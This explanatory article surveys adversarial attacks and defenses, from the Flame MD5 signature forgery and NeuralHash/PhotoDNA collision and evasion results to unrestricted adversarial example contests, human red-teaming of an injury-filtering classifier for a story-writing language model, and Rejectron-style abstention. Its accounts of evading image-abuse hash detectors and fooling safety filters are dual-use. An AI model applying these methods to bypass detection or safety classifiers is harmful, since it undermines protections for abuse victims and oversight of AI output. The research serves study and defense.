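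The attackers behind Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, needed only a collision to forge a Microsoft signature. Windows installs an update only if its signature traces back to Microsoft, and one Microsoft licensing service still signed the MD5 hashes of certificates. The attackers prepared two certificates with the same hash, a harmless one that the service would sign automatically and another that let its holder sign Windows software. They copied the signature from the first to the second, which let Flame spread across local networks disguised as a Windows update. Because they needed the collision before they requested the signature, they had to predict the serial number and dates that the service would insert. The same attack would not work on an honest contract signed with MD5 years earlier, because replacing it would take a second preimage.

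### Random and worst-case inputs

"Given an input" leaves open who gives it. Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004), in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, show that the answer changes what a definition guarantees. They consider a family of hash functions, in which a public key K selects one function, H_K. Of their seven definitions, three concern finding an input for a given hash, and the other four concern matching pairs:

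| Definition | Key | Given input | Closest case for a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sec | Random | Random | Random starting input |
| eSec ("everywhere") | Random | Worst case | Fixed starting input |
| aSec ("always") | Worst case | Random | Random starting input, for one particular classifier |
| Coll | Random | None | Attacker-chosen input |

In eSec, the attacker may pick the given input but must commit to it before seeing the key. Rogaway and Shrimpton prove that this version is equivalent to using the worst-case input. In Coll, the attacker has full freedom of choice because he sees the key before choosing anything.

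Collision resistance implies both Sec and eSec, because anyone who can match a given input can pick that input and end up with a colliding pair. The reverse fails, and two of Rogaway and Shrimpton's constructions show why:

- Take a good hash function and change it so that the input of all zeros and the input of all ones have the same hash. A random input is almost never one of these two, so the function still satisfies Sec. An attacker who can choose has a collision immediately.
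- Take a function that satisfies eSec and a public string c, and let h be the hash of c under the key K. Change the function so that "ones followed by h" gets the same hash as "zeros followed by h". Anyone who knows K can compute h and write down the collision. An attacker who must commit to one of the inputs beforehand cannot, because he doesn't yet know h.

The classifier counterpart of the all-zeros function is a network with excellent average robustness and two known bad inputs.

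Even collision resistance (Coll) doesn't imply aSec. A hash family may contain one key for which every input has the same hash. A random key will almost never be that one, so the family can still satisfy Coll, but anyone using that key has no protection. Similarly, good average results over many training runs don't guarantee good results from the particular network a company installed.

Rogaway and Shrimpton leave out the combination of a fixed key and a fixed input. Whenever a matching input exists for such a combination, some program prints it, even if nobody knows how to write that program, so a definition that requires that no successful attacker exist could never be met. A hash function that shortens its inputs must have collisions, so its security rests entirely on how hard they are to find. The spammer with the watch advertisement also faces a fixed combination, with one message and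 one installed filter, but it makes sense to ask whether a successful version of her message exists because there may be none. If a certificate covers all of her allowed changes and the filter's label is correct, she can't succeed however much computing she uses.

### Perceptual image hashes

Ordinary hash functions are useless for recognising altered copies of a picture, because changing one pixel changes the whole hash. A *perceptual hash function* gives similar pictures equal or similar hashes. Online services use these functions to find copies of known prohibited images, especially images of child sexual abuse. Apple announced a plan in 2021 to use NeuralHash for this purpose and withdrew the plan after criticism, though the function remains on its devices.

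NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn a picture into 128 numbers. It then compares those numbers with 96 flat boundaries and records one bit for each, according to which side of the boundary the picture falls on. Each bit is therefore the output of a small two-label classifier. The system can face three different attacks:

| Goal | What the attacker starts with | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|
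| Match a given image | The hash of a prohibited image | Someone who wants an innocent person reported |
| Make any matching pair | Nothing in particular | Someone who can get one picture into the database and send the other to his victims |
| Stop a given image from matching | A prohibited image | Someone who wants to store or share it |

Preventing a match takes no special attack on an ordinary hash function, because any change to a file changes its hash. To evade a perceptual hash, an attacker must start from a fixed input and preserve its content, as the pirate does with the boxing match.

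In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and attacked it with full knowledge of the network, using 10,000 ordinary photographs. To prevent a match, they altered each photograph until at least one bit of its hash changed. This worked on 100% of the photographs when they could change any pixel, 99.95% when they could change only edges, and 98.21% when they changed as few pixels as possible, an average of 21.5. A real system may tolerate a few differing bits, so they also tried to change more than half of the bits, and succeeded every time.

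To create a match, they had to make all 96 bits of a photograph's hash agree with a hash in a stand-in database of 20,580 dog pictures. They succeeded with 90.81% of the photographs, taking 1,190 optimisation steps on average, compared with about five to change a single bit. They aimed each photograph at the closest hash in the database, so 90.81% is the success rate of an attacker with 20,580 acceptable targets. The rate for one given dog picture could be lower.

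Other researchers have matched the hashes of given images directly. In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) made tiny changes to one image to give it exactly the same hash as another. With full knowledge of the function, they succeeded for nearly every pair they tried. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) reconstructed how PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used function, works. They report success rates at or near 100% for collisions, second preimages and avoiding detection, in seconds or minutes on a laptop.

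When attackers don't know the function, the goals differ much more in difficulty. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found that attackers limited to queries almost never reached a specific hash. The exception was NeuralHash, where they succeeded 43% of the time at a threshold so loose that many unaltered pictures already matched. Stopping a match can be easy even without queries. Struppek and colleagues found that mirroring a picture, which anyone can do in an image editor and later undo, changed 29% of its NeuralHash bits on average.

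An attacker who wants any matching pair can succeed without altering a picture. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, computed NeuralHash for 202,599 celebrity photographs and found 12 pairs of clearly different pictures with identical hashes. The first appeared after about 2¹⁶ photographs, or some 70,000, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash would need around 2⁴⁸. They found none in an equally large set of pictures without people, because the hash bits for those pictures are close to fair, independent coin tosses. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits had the same value more than 65% of the time and many bits were correlated, so the hash was effectively only about 31 bits long.

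*Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) credits earlier investigators with finding exact NeuralHash collisions between unaltered images in 2021 by searching public pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's claim that theirs were the first therefore seems too strong.

A test on random pairs would have missed these 12 matches. The 202,599 photographs form about 20.5 billion pairs, so only about one pair in 1.7 billion matches. This is consistent with *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which reports a NeuralHash collision rate of 0.00% on sampled pairs of different images. Anyone who can compare all the hashes in a large collection will still find such matches.

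In the same experiment, the function missed 64.7% of at least 4,629 near-duplicate photographs of faces because their hashes were not identical. Accepting slightly different hashes, as PhotoDNA already does, would reduce these misses but create more false matches. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel raised PhotoDNA's distance threshold from 150 to 175, the misses fell from 24.1% to 17.8%, while the false matches rose from 1 to 32. Apple's engineers have said their system would have acted only after about 30 matches on one account. This rule makes an accusation based on chance matches much less likely, but someone who can reliably make matching pictures can send 30 of them.

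### How far the analogy holds

A signature scheme can satisfy its strict definition because its designer decides what counts as a valid signature. It is always clear whether a message is a forgery, because the signer either signed it or did not. A classifier has to reproduce labels that its designer does not decide, and people don't always agree on them. Even Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had to judge by eye whether two faces looked alike, and they counted the unclear cases in the function's favour.

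Classifiers also make ordinary errors far more often than a cryptographer would accept. A filter may miss 1% of inputs, while a random guess at a 160-bit hash succeeds once in 2¹⁶⁰ tries. If the underlying problem is hard, a designer can make a forger's chances as small as they like by using longer keys. Adding training data doesn't guarantee a similar improvement in a classifier. Some researchers have written cryptographic definitions for defended classifiers, but no one has shown that finding an error in an ordinary trained network is as hard as factoring. An attacker can find some error in nearly every image classifier, so checking whether any error can be found doesn't separate good classifiers from bad ones.

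As with the two spammers, finding an error when the attacker can choose any input doesn't show that a particular input is vulnerable. MD5 is the clearest case, because an attacker can find collisions in seconds but still can't feasibly find second preimages. Goldwasser and colleagues complained that people called signature schemes "secure" without saying against which attack, three decades before Carlini and colleagues made the same point about defended classifiers.

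MD5 also shows that a failure can matter even if only an attacker who freely chooses the inputs can exploit it. Attackers exploited MD5 collisions by finding a service that would automatically sign a document they had written themselves, although the collisions had seemed harmless to anyone protecting an existing document.

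## Experiments in which the attacker could submit anything

In benchmarks with a small perturbation budget, researchers can assume that an altered picture keeps its original label. If the attacker can submit anything, there is no original label, so people have to judge what each input shows. A mistake by these judges can then count as a success for the attacker, as a mistake by the classifier does.

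### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a public contest with prizes for defenders and attackers. A defender submits a classifier that labels pictures "bird" or "bicycle" and may abstain. An attacker wins by sending one picture that plainly shows a bird and gets the label "bicycle", or the reverse. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) invited attackers to send "absolutely any image of a bird or a bicycle". Attackers could take a photograph, render a scene in 3D software, combine several pictures or use a generative model.

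Benchmarks with a small perturbation budget cover very few of the pictures an attacker could send. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with images of 229 by 229 pixels and 256 possible values per pixel. They take 40,152 test images and let each pixel move by up to 16 levels either way, which gives it about 32 possible values. The share of all possible images that lie near at least one test image is then at most

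40,152 × 32^(229²) / 256^(229²)

or about one in 10⁴⁷³⁵⁴. Nearly all the other images are meaningless noise, though, so the fraction is no guide to how many pictures of birds and bicycles a small budget leaves out.

The contest needed a task that people can do reliably with any picture, because attackers would otherwise submit pictures on which people disagree. Brown and colleagues also avoided tasks that a programmer could solve with hand-written code, since they wanted to study the security of learned systems. Classifiers could already reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test pictures of birds and bicycles.

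At least three people would judge each picture from an attacker. It counted only if all of them agreed on the following:

- The picture definitely contained one of the two objects and definitely didn't contain the other, even as a drawing or a toy.
- The object filled at least half the picture, and no part of it was cut off or hidden.
- The object was real, or a rendering realistic enough to look like a photograph.

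An attacker could therefore use any method to produce a picture of a bird, but some pictures would not count, such as a cartoon, a sparrow half behind a branch or a parrot perched on a handlebar. In the earlier notation, the attacker has no starting input, and C is the set of pictures that every judge accepts.

Requiring the judges to agree unanimously removes most disputed pictures, but an attacker who keeps submitting them may still get one through. If each of three judges has an independent 50% chance of accepting a doubtful picture, the chance that all three accept it is 12.5%. A team could send ten pictures a day, and if all ten are doubtful, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%. Defenders could appeal to a review board, which could ask more people or overrule the first judges.

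Attackers would know everything about each classifier, including its training code and parameters. They could test millions of pictures on their own computers and submit only those that worked, so the limit of ten a day would hardly protect the defender. Brown and colleagues chose these rules because they wanted classifiers that make no confident mistakes, rather than ones whose mistakes are hard to find.

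A single confident mistake was enough to defeat a defence, but abstaining didn't count as a mistake. Defenders could use any rule for abstaining, and could abstain on every picture an attacker sent. To exclude classifiers that always abstain, the organisers would test each one on a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures. Brown and colleagues require 80% accuracy on this test in the main text, but in the detailed proposal they require perfect accuracy on 80% of the pictures and let the classifier abstain on the other 20%. The second version is stricter, because 80% accuracy alone would admit a classifier that confidently mislabels some ordinary pictures and would soon lose to a test set attack.

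Half of the prize money was for defenders. Every few weeks, the organisers would pick promising defences and offer a small reward to the first team that broke each one. The first of these defences to stay unbroken for 90 days would win the defenders' half. A team could also put up the reward for its own defence, and would get the money back if nobody broke it. The organisers would publish new attacks every week, and a new defence had to withstand all the earlier attacks to enter.

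### The warm-up and the unopened contest

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted to know that somebody could build a classifier for this task that resisted standard attacks. They set up a warm-up with three fixed methods of attack:

- *SPSA* makes small ℓ∞ changes, and estimates from the classifier's scores which changes do the most harm. It supplied 1,000 pictures.
- The *spatial attack* tries a grid of rotations and shifts. It also supplied 1,000 pictures.
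- The *boundary attack* makes small ℓ2 changes by moving along the decision boundary. It supplied 100 pictures.

All three methods alter a picture from the contest's own dataset. The warm-up attacker therefore had a random starting input and couldn't invent a new picture.

Brown and colleagues warned that an ineffective defence could pass the warm-up, and wrote one to demonstrate this. Their defence adds random noise to each picture and rounds the classifier's scores to 0 or 1. The noise moves the decision boundary slightly at every query, so the boundary attack can't follow the boundary. The rounding hides the gradual changes in score that SPSA needs. The spatial attack still works, because it only tries positions one after another.

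The project's own page, GitHub's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the accuracy of each submission when the classifier could abstain on 20% of the pictures:

| Classifier | Spatial attack | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network trained on ImageNet | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

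The open phase seems never to have started. The GitHub page still has a notice that the organisers are checking the latest submission and preparing to launch the full contest. A copy at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the notice to April 2020. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing of the same project, dates the last change to the code to 17 September 2020. Users later asked the organisers whether they had abandoned the contest, according to the list of discussions at Ecosyste.ms. Qin and Uesato's perfect score was therefore achieved against attackers who had to alter a given picture, and it doesn't show how long their classifier would have lasted against people who could submit any picture of a bird.

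*What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) describes a more recent open contest, this one for language models. In August 2025, OpenAI offered a prize pool of $500,000 for vulnerabilities in two of its models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can download these models, so participants had the same full access that Brown and colleagues planned to give. But the vulnerabilities had to be new, while an attacker who needs only one failure could use a known one. Participants therefore had a harder goal than they would have had in the bird-or-bicycle contest.

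### Pictures generated from scratch

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network, called a *generator*, to draw new pictures that fool a classifier. The generator takes a list of random numbers z and a requested label s, and produces a picture g(z, s). It was trained against a second network, which was trained to tell the generator's pictures from real ones. An additional classifier, c, checks that each picture has the requested label.

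To attack a classifier f, Song and colleagues choose a label s, such as "3", and a specific wrong label t, such as "8". They then search for numbers z that make this total as small as possible:

−log f(t | x) + λ₁ · average over i of max(|zᵢ − z⁰ᵢ| − d, 0) − λ₂ · log c(s | x)

Here x is the picture g(z, s), f(t | x) is classifier f's confidence in label t, and c(s | x) is classifier c's confidence in label s. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the second and third terms.

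1. The first term falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident that the picture is an "8".
2. The second term is zero as long as every number in z stays within a margin d of a random starting list z⁰. Without it, the search might end at the same picture every time.
3. The third term falls as the additional classifier becomes more confident that the picture is still a "3".

Small shifts in z can be enough because their effects add up. Suppose z has 100 numbers and the classifier's score changes by about 1 for each unit of change in any of them. Moving every number by 0.1 in the right direction changes the score by about 10. Researchers had already used this argument to explain why tiny changes to many pixels can fool a classifier.

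The additional classifier can make mistakes too, so five people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled each picture. They could also answer that none of the labels fit. The majority answer counted as the true label. On ordinary MNIST digits, it matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues first attacked two MNIST classifiers with certificates against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. For each digit, they generated 1,000 pictures that the classifier mislabelled. People recognised the intended digit in 86.6% of the pictures for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. The certificates prove that an attack within the 0.1 limit can succeed on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of starting images, respectively.

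The certificates' percentages are out of all the starting images, while those from Song and colleagues are out of only the generated pictures that had already fooled the classifier. Song and colleagues' results show that an attacker can produce plenty of readable digits that the classifiers get wrong, but not that the classifiers fail on nearly 90% of digits. As Song and colleagues say, the results don't refute the certificates either, because the generated pictures need not be near any certified image.

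The human check made a large difference for some digits. When the generator was supposed to draw a "1", people agreed with the label only 48.3% of the time for the first classifier and 57.3% for the second. Without the check, Song and colleagues would have counted about half of these pictures as successful attacks, even though the generator had failed to draw a recognizable "1".

They then attacked three adversarially trained networks, this time with a specific wrong label for each picture. The results for small changes are for comparison, and come from attacks that could use any wrong label:

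| Network's task | Success with small changes | Share of generated pictures with the intended true label |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Photographed house numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces, labelled male or female | 20.5% | 91.1% |

An attacker could also reach similar success rates against the certified classifiers with larger pixel changes, but people would notice them more often. Song and colleagues showed people an altered digit beside an ordinary one. For the first certified classifier, people picked out the altered digit 92.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for generated digits and 50% expected from guessing.

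Pictures that fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network fooled other classifiers less often. Without added pixel noise, between 4.9% and 22.9% of them fooled each of five other networks.

The attacker in these experiments had less freedom than Song and colleagues' definition allows, which includes any picture whose true label differs from the classifier's. The attacker could use only pictures the generator can draw, and each search stayed close to a random starting list of numbers, z⁰. *AT-GAN* (2019), a later study of generated attacks, also describes the method as a search within a neighbourhood of z⁰. The method is therefore similar to a random start, except that the limit applies to the numbers behind the picture instead of its pixels. The attacker can also discard a failed search and draw a new z⁰.

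### Photographs that nobody altered

An attacker doesn't need a generator if enough suitable photographs already exist. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, carried out something close to a test set attack on a large scale, and collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that a common classifier gets wrong. They called the collection ImageNet-A and assembled it in five steps:

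1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and avoided classes that are easy to confuse. Mistaking one breed of terrier for another is forgivable, but mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is not.
2. They downloaded pictures that people had tagged with one of these classes on iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites.
3. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ten crops of each picture. They discarded the picture if the networks labelled any crop correctly, or if either one gave the correct label more than 15% confidence.
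4. They kept at most 15 pictures of each confusion, such as Persian cats labelled "lynx", so that common mistakes didn't dominate.
5. Graduate students looked through the remaining pictures and selected clear ones that showed only one of the classes.

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes step 3 as removing pictures the network misclassifies with low confidence. In the original procedure, the limit applies to confidence in the correct label, so a picture could stay even if the network's confidence was spread across several wrong labels.

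For dragonflies, Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 pictures. They kept the 8,925 that the networks got wrong, then cut these to 1,452 by limiting how often the same confusion could appear. The students picked 80 of those and could have picked hundreds more with more time.

Step 5 was necessary because step 3 also collects pictures with wrong tags. Suppose 1% of the dragonfly tags, or 814, were wrong. Most of those pictures would pass the filter, since the networks' predictions would correctly differ from the tags, and they could make up as much as 9% of the 8,925 remaining. When an attacker, or a researcher acting as one, searches for disagreements, the pictures selected have a much higher rate of label errors than the original set.

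A network can usually label at least 90% of ordinary ImageNet pictures in these classes correctly. On ImageNet-A, the networks in the paper did far worse:

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained again from scratch | 2.2% |
| Adversarially trained network | 1.7% |
| ResNet-152, a larger version | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50 with about ten times as much training data | 11.4% |
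| DeiT-base, a network with a different design | 28.2% |
| Graduate students (estimate) | about 90% |

The first row shows that the errors don't depend on the exact parameters of the networks that did the filtering. Training on small changes didn't help, and neither did training on 80% of ImageNet-A itself, which left accuracy on the other 20% below 2%. All these networks date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores aren't evidence about 2026 classifiers.

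Even a perfect score would not show that a newer classifier is safe from this kind of attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues chose pictures that fooled ResNet-50, so for any other network the pictures are just a fixed list of hard inputs. An attacker would use the newer classifier in step 3 and collect a new list of pictures that fool it.

The attacker could pick any public photograph of the 200 subjects, but couldn't stage a scene or alter a picture. Someone with a camera could do more, by staging scenes that exploit the patterns the search revealed in the networks' mistakes. The networks associate snow with shovels, wood with nails, and feeders with hummingbirds. They classified different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

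Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 2,000 pictures that ResNet-50 labels with high confidence even though they belong to none of the classes it was trained on. Ideally, the network would abstain on these. The bird-or-bicycle contest excluded such pictures, because a picture had to show a bird or a bicycle to count as an attack.

### Story continuations written by people

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, paid people to write any text they liked that would fool a classifier. They were testing whether adversarial training could make failures extremely rare in a system where even one would be unacceptable. As a harmless substitute for such a system, they used a story-writing program that must not injure its characters. A language model reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth. The classifier scores the proposal, and the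 system discards it if the score suggests that a character suffers a new injury.

An attacker wrote or edited both the opening sentences and the continuation, and could see the classifier's score at every attempt. To succeed, the text had to describe an injury that the classifier missed. In the timed attacks, two other contractors decided whether the text described an injury, and a third settled disagreements.

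Ziegler and colleagues trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled texts, and then added attacks in three rounds:

1. People wrote 1,492 texts for training without assistance.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased successful attacks to produce 12,514 more.
3. People produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

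They replaced an equal number of ordinary training texts each time, so the later classifiers had different examples but not more of them. They then measured how long people took, on average, to find a text that fooled the first and last classifiers:

| Attacker | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
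| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Training roughly doubled the time needed to find each failure, but the tool cancelled most of that gain. A person with the tool needed 26 minutes to fool the trained classifier, only slightly longer than a person without it needed to fool the untrained one. Texts that fooled the last classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

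This improvement did not show up on ordinary text. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new texts from the story archive and the language model, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The untrained classifier and the fully trained one each missed two of these. That is a rate of about 0.08%, but with so few misses the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%, so a test of this size cannot detect a twofold improvement.

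About one in 50,000 ordinary texts, counting the harmless ones, would contain an injury that the classifier missed. Writing such a text with the tool took less than half an hour. The comparison is rough, because the classifier may not have been equally strict in both cases. During the training rounds, a text counted as a successful attack if it scored below 0.05. For the test on ordinary text, Ziegler and colleagues used thresholds of about 0.002, so a text that scored 0.03 would pass the first threshold but not the second.

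The stricter threshold made the classifier reject about a quarter of harmless texts. This did little damage to the stories, because the language model could generate another sentence. When people compared the filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered version 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A spam filter, by contrast, can't ask the sender of a legitimate message to write a different one.

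The attacks on the trained classifier also seemed less serious. The worst of ten attacks on the untrained classifier implied that a character had lost his only hand. In the worst of ten on the trained classifier, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies only that he had died. One researcher rated these texts without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The sample was small, and the comparison depends on that one person's judgement.

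The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the better-trained classifiers, where clear injuries were harder to hide. But members of the research team using the same tool found attacks that contained direct and obvious injuries, partly because they searched in different ways. The times in the table therefore depend on who was attacking, and a more skilled attacker might need much less than 26 minutes.

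These attackers had more freedom than a user of the finished system would have, because a user could write the opening of the story but the language model would write the continuation. Some of the successful attacks may contain sentences that the model would almost never propose, and the system would fail on them only if the model proposed those sentences.

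## Defences against attacker-chosen inputs

Adversarial training slowed the people attacking the story classifier, but they still found a new failure in under an hour on average. More training data alone can't stop attackers who may submit anything, because they can choose inputs that resemble nothing in the training set. If the classifier has to label every input, nobody can guarantee that it will label these inputs correctly. Guarantees become possible if it may abstain, and they cover more cases if it can look at many submitted inputs before deciding which to label.

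### Learning an interval

Suppose each input is a number, and its true label is positive if the number lies between two unknown limits and negative otherwise. The training examples are 1 and 9, which are negative, and 4, 5 and 6, which are positive. The lower limit must be between 1 and 4 and the upper limit between 6 and 9, but the examples don't show exactly where.

An attacker submits the number 2. The correct label is positive if the limits are 1.5 and 7, and negative if they are 3 and 7. Both pairs fit every training example, so either answer could be wrong. An attacker who knows the limits can submit thousands of numbers from the part of the gap that the classifier gets wrong. More training examples make the gaps narrower, so ordinary inputs rarely fall into them, but an attacker can still choose inputs that do.

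A classifier that abstains between 1 and 4 and between 6 and 9 makes no errors, whatever the attacker submits, because all the limits that fit the training examples give the same labels outside those ranges.

Abstaining in these gaps rarely affects ordinary users, as long as the training set includes at least one positive example. If a new ordinary input comes from the same source as the n training examples, it falls in a gap only if it is the lowest positive, the highest positive, or the nearest negative on either side among all n + 1 numbers. At most four numbers fit that description, and the new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The chance of abstaining on it is therefore at most 4/(n + 1), or about 0.4% with 1,000 examples.

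This method fails if all 1,000 training examples are negative. The true interval could then lie in any gap between two neighbouring examples, and abstaining in every gap would mean abstaining on nearly everything. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use this case in *Beyond Perturbations* to show why a defender should look at the test inputs before deciding where to abstain. Their classifier abstains only in gaps that contain more than k test inputs and answers "negative" everywhere else. Since the true interval contains no training example, it fits inside a single gap, so the classifier gets at most k test inputs wrong.

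With 1,000 test inputs and k = 15, an ordinary batch has only about a 1.5% chance of putting 16 or more inputs in the same gap. An attacker who fills a gap with hundreds of copies of one mistake makes the classifier abstain there, and one who stays within the limit causes at most 15 errors. He could instead crowd gaps to make the classifier abstain on the ordinary inputs in them, but 1,000 inputs can crowd at most 62 of the 1,001 gaps.

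### Abstaining after seeing the test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this from intervals to any class C of classifiers with a finite *VC dimension* d. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in C can label in every possible way. For intervals, d = 2. An interval can contain both, either one or neither of two numbers, but it can't contain the outer two of three numbers without the middle one.

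The defender and the attacker move in this order:

1. The defender trains an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples of ordinary data.
2. Chance draws n more ordinary inputs as a test set.
3. The attacker replaces as many test inputs as he likes with anything he likes. He knows the training data, the true labels, h and the defender's algorithm, and has unlimited computing power.
4. The defender sees the resulting test set, without labels, and decides which inputs to label with h and which to reject, that is, abstain on.

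For the last move, the defender uses an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Search C for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training example and disagrees with h on as many of the test inputs not yet rejected as possible.
2. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test set, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and search again.
3. Otherwise stop, and label the remaining inputs with h.

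The true rule f is in C and agrees with h on every training example. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, the search could pick f as c, so the algorithm would continue. When it stops, the errors make up at most a fraction ε of the test set, whatever the attacker submitted. It stops after at most 1/ε rounds because each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test set.

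It also rejects few ordinary inputs. Each c agrees with h on all the training examples, so Rejectron never rejects one of those. The ordinary test inputs come from the same source, and a limited VC dimension makes it unlikely that a few rounds of rejection would spare every training example and still remove many ordinary inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the original test inputs that Rejectron would reject is at most

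(1/n) · ((2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))

A smaller ε allows fewer errors but more rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues balance the two by setting ε to

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

which then limits both rates. For intervals, with δ = 1%, it gives:

| Training inputs, and test inputs | Limit on each rate | Errors allowed in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.6% | about 760 |
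| 100,000 | 2.7% | about 2,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.92% | about 9,200 |

These limits matter most against the repeated test set attack, which can push the error rate of any fixed classifier with a known mistake close to 100%. If an attacker fills a batch of 10,000 with copies of one mistake, Rejectron will be wrong on at most 7.6% of the batch. But an attacker who needs only one failure may still succeed, because the theorem allows hundreds of errors. Setting ε below 1/n would rule out every error, but the limit on rejected ordinary inputs would then exceed 100%, so the classifier might abstain on everything.

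The guarantee on ordinary inputs doesn't cover the attacker's replacements. If the attacker replaces 40% of the test set, the defender may have to reject all of that 40%, as well as up to ε* of the set. Rejecting the replacements is often right, since many of them may be impossible to label from the training data.

### What the guarantee requires

The true rule must belong to C and stay the same between training and testing. Goldwasser and colleagues give illegal images as a case where this is plausible, because US law defines them by their content alone. If the law changed, the guarantee would no longer apply. The rule must also fit the data almost perfectly. If the best classifier in C gets up to 1% of ordinary and test inputs wrong, no algorithm can guarantee keeping both errors and rejections below about 3.5%.

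The amount of data needed is another obstacle. For a class with d = 1,000, a million training examples and a million test inputs give a limit of about 20%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with n training examples and n test inputs, no algorithm can in general reduce the sum of the two rates below a constant times √(d/n). Ordinary learning, where test inputs come from the same source as training inputs, has a much lower error rate of roughly d/n. The difference comes from having to withstand an arbitrary test set.

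The defender must also be able to wait for a batch. A website that has to show pictures immediately could run the check once a day and take down rejected pictures afterwards. This limits the damage from a picture that an attacker wants to spread for months, but it may be too late for a fraudulent email, which can deceive its recipient within minutes.

Finally, Rejectron needs a subroutine for *empirical risk minimisation*, which means finding the classifier in C with the fewest errors on any set of labelled examples. Each round of Rejectron runs the subroutine once on an artificial dataset in which the training examples keep h's labels and the remaining test inputs get the opposite labels. The dataset repeats each training example n + 1 times, so that disagreeing with h on even one of them adds more errors than disagreeing on the whole test set could remove. For large neural networks, no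 known subroutine is certain to find the best classifier, so a program that uses ordinary training instead has no guarantee.

### A test with repeated letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 examples of eight lower-case letters. For the attack, they found one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels. The test set was half near-copies and half ordinary letters.

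The defence trained a second classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, and rejected the inputs that this classifier confidently placed in the test set. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and left few errors among the letters it labelled. SelectiveNet, then a leading method for abstention, accepts or rejects each input independently of the others. It rejected 24% of the attacked test set, only slightly more than the 21% it rejected when all the letters were ordinary, and it still made the repeated mistakes.

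SelectiveNet did much better when capital letters replaced the near-copies. The inputs it rejected, mostly capitals, made up 46% of that test set, and its reported error rate was 0.81%. A single capital already looks unlike the training data, whereas a repeated mistake can look normal until the defender sees thousands of copies.

The experiment was small, and the attacker did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew the defender was looking for clusters could have used many different mistakes. Rejectron's theorem covers that attacker too, but the simplified version of Rejectron used on the letters doesn't have the same guarantee.

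### Putting a price on abstention

Limiting errors and rejections separately can be inefficient if the defender mainly cares about their combined loss. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, assign a loss of 1 to each error and a smaller fixed loss α to each abstention. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) If a person checks every input on which the classifier abstains, and a mistake is as bad as ten checks, α is 0.1.

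Their method, min-max abstention, considers every classifier in C that fits the training data, because any of them could be the true rule. For each possible choice of abstentions, it calculates the loss under the least favourable of these classifiers, then picks the choice for which that loss is lowest. The calculation uses only the training examples and the unlabelled test set, so the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's plans. The method may also abstain on an input with some probability between 0 and 1.

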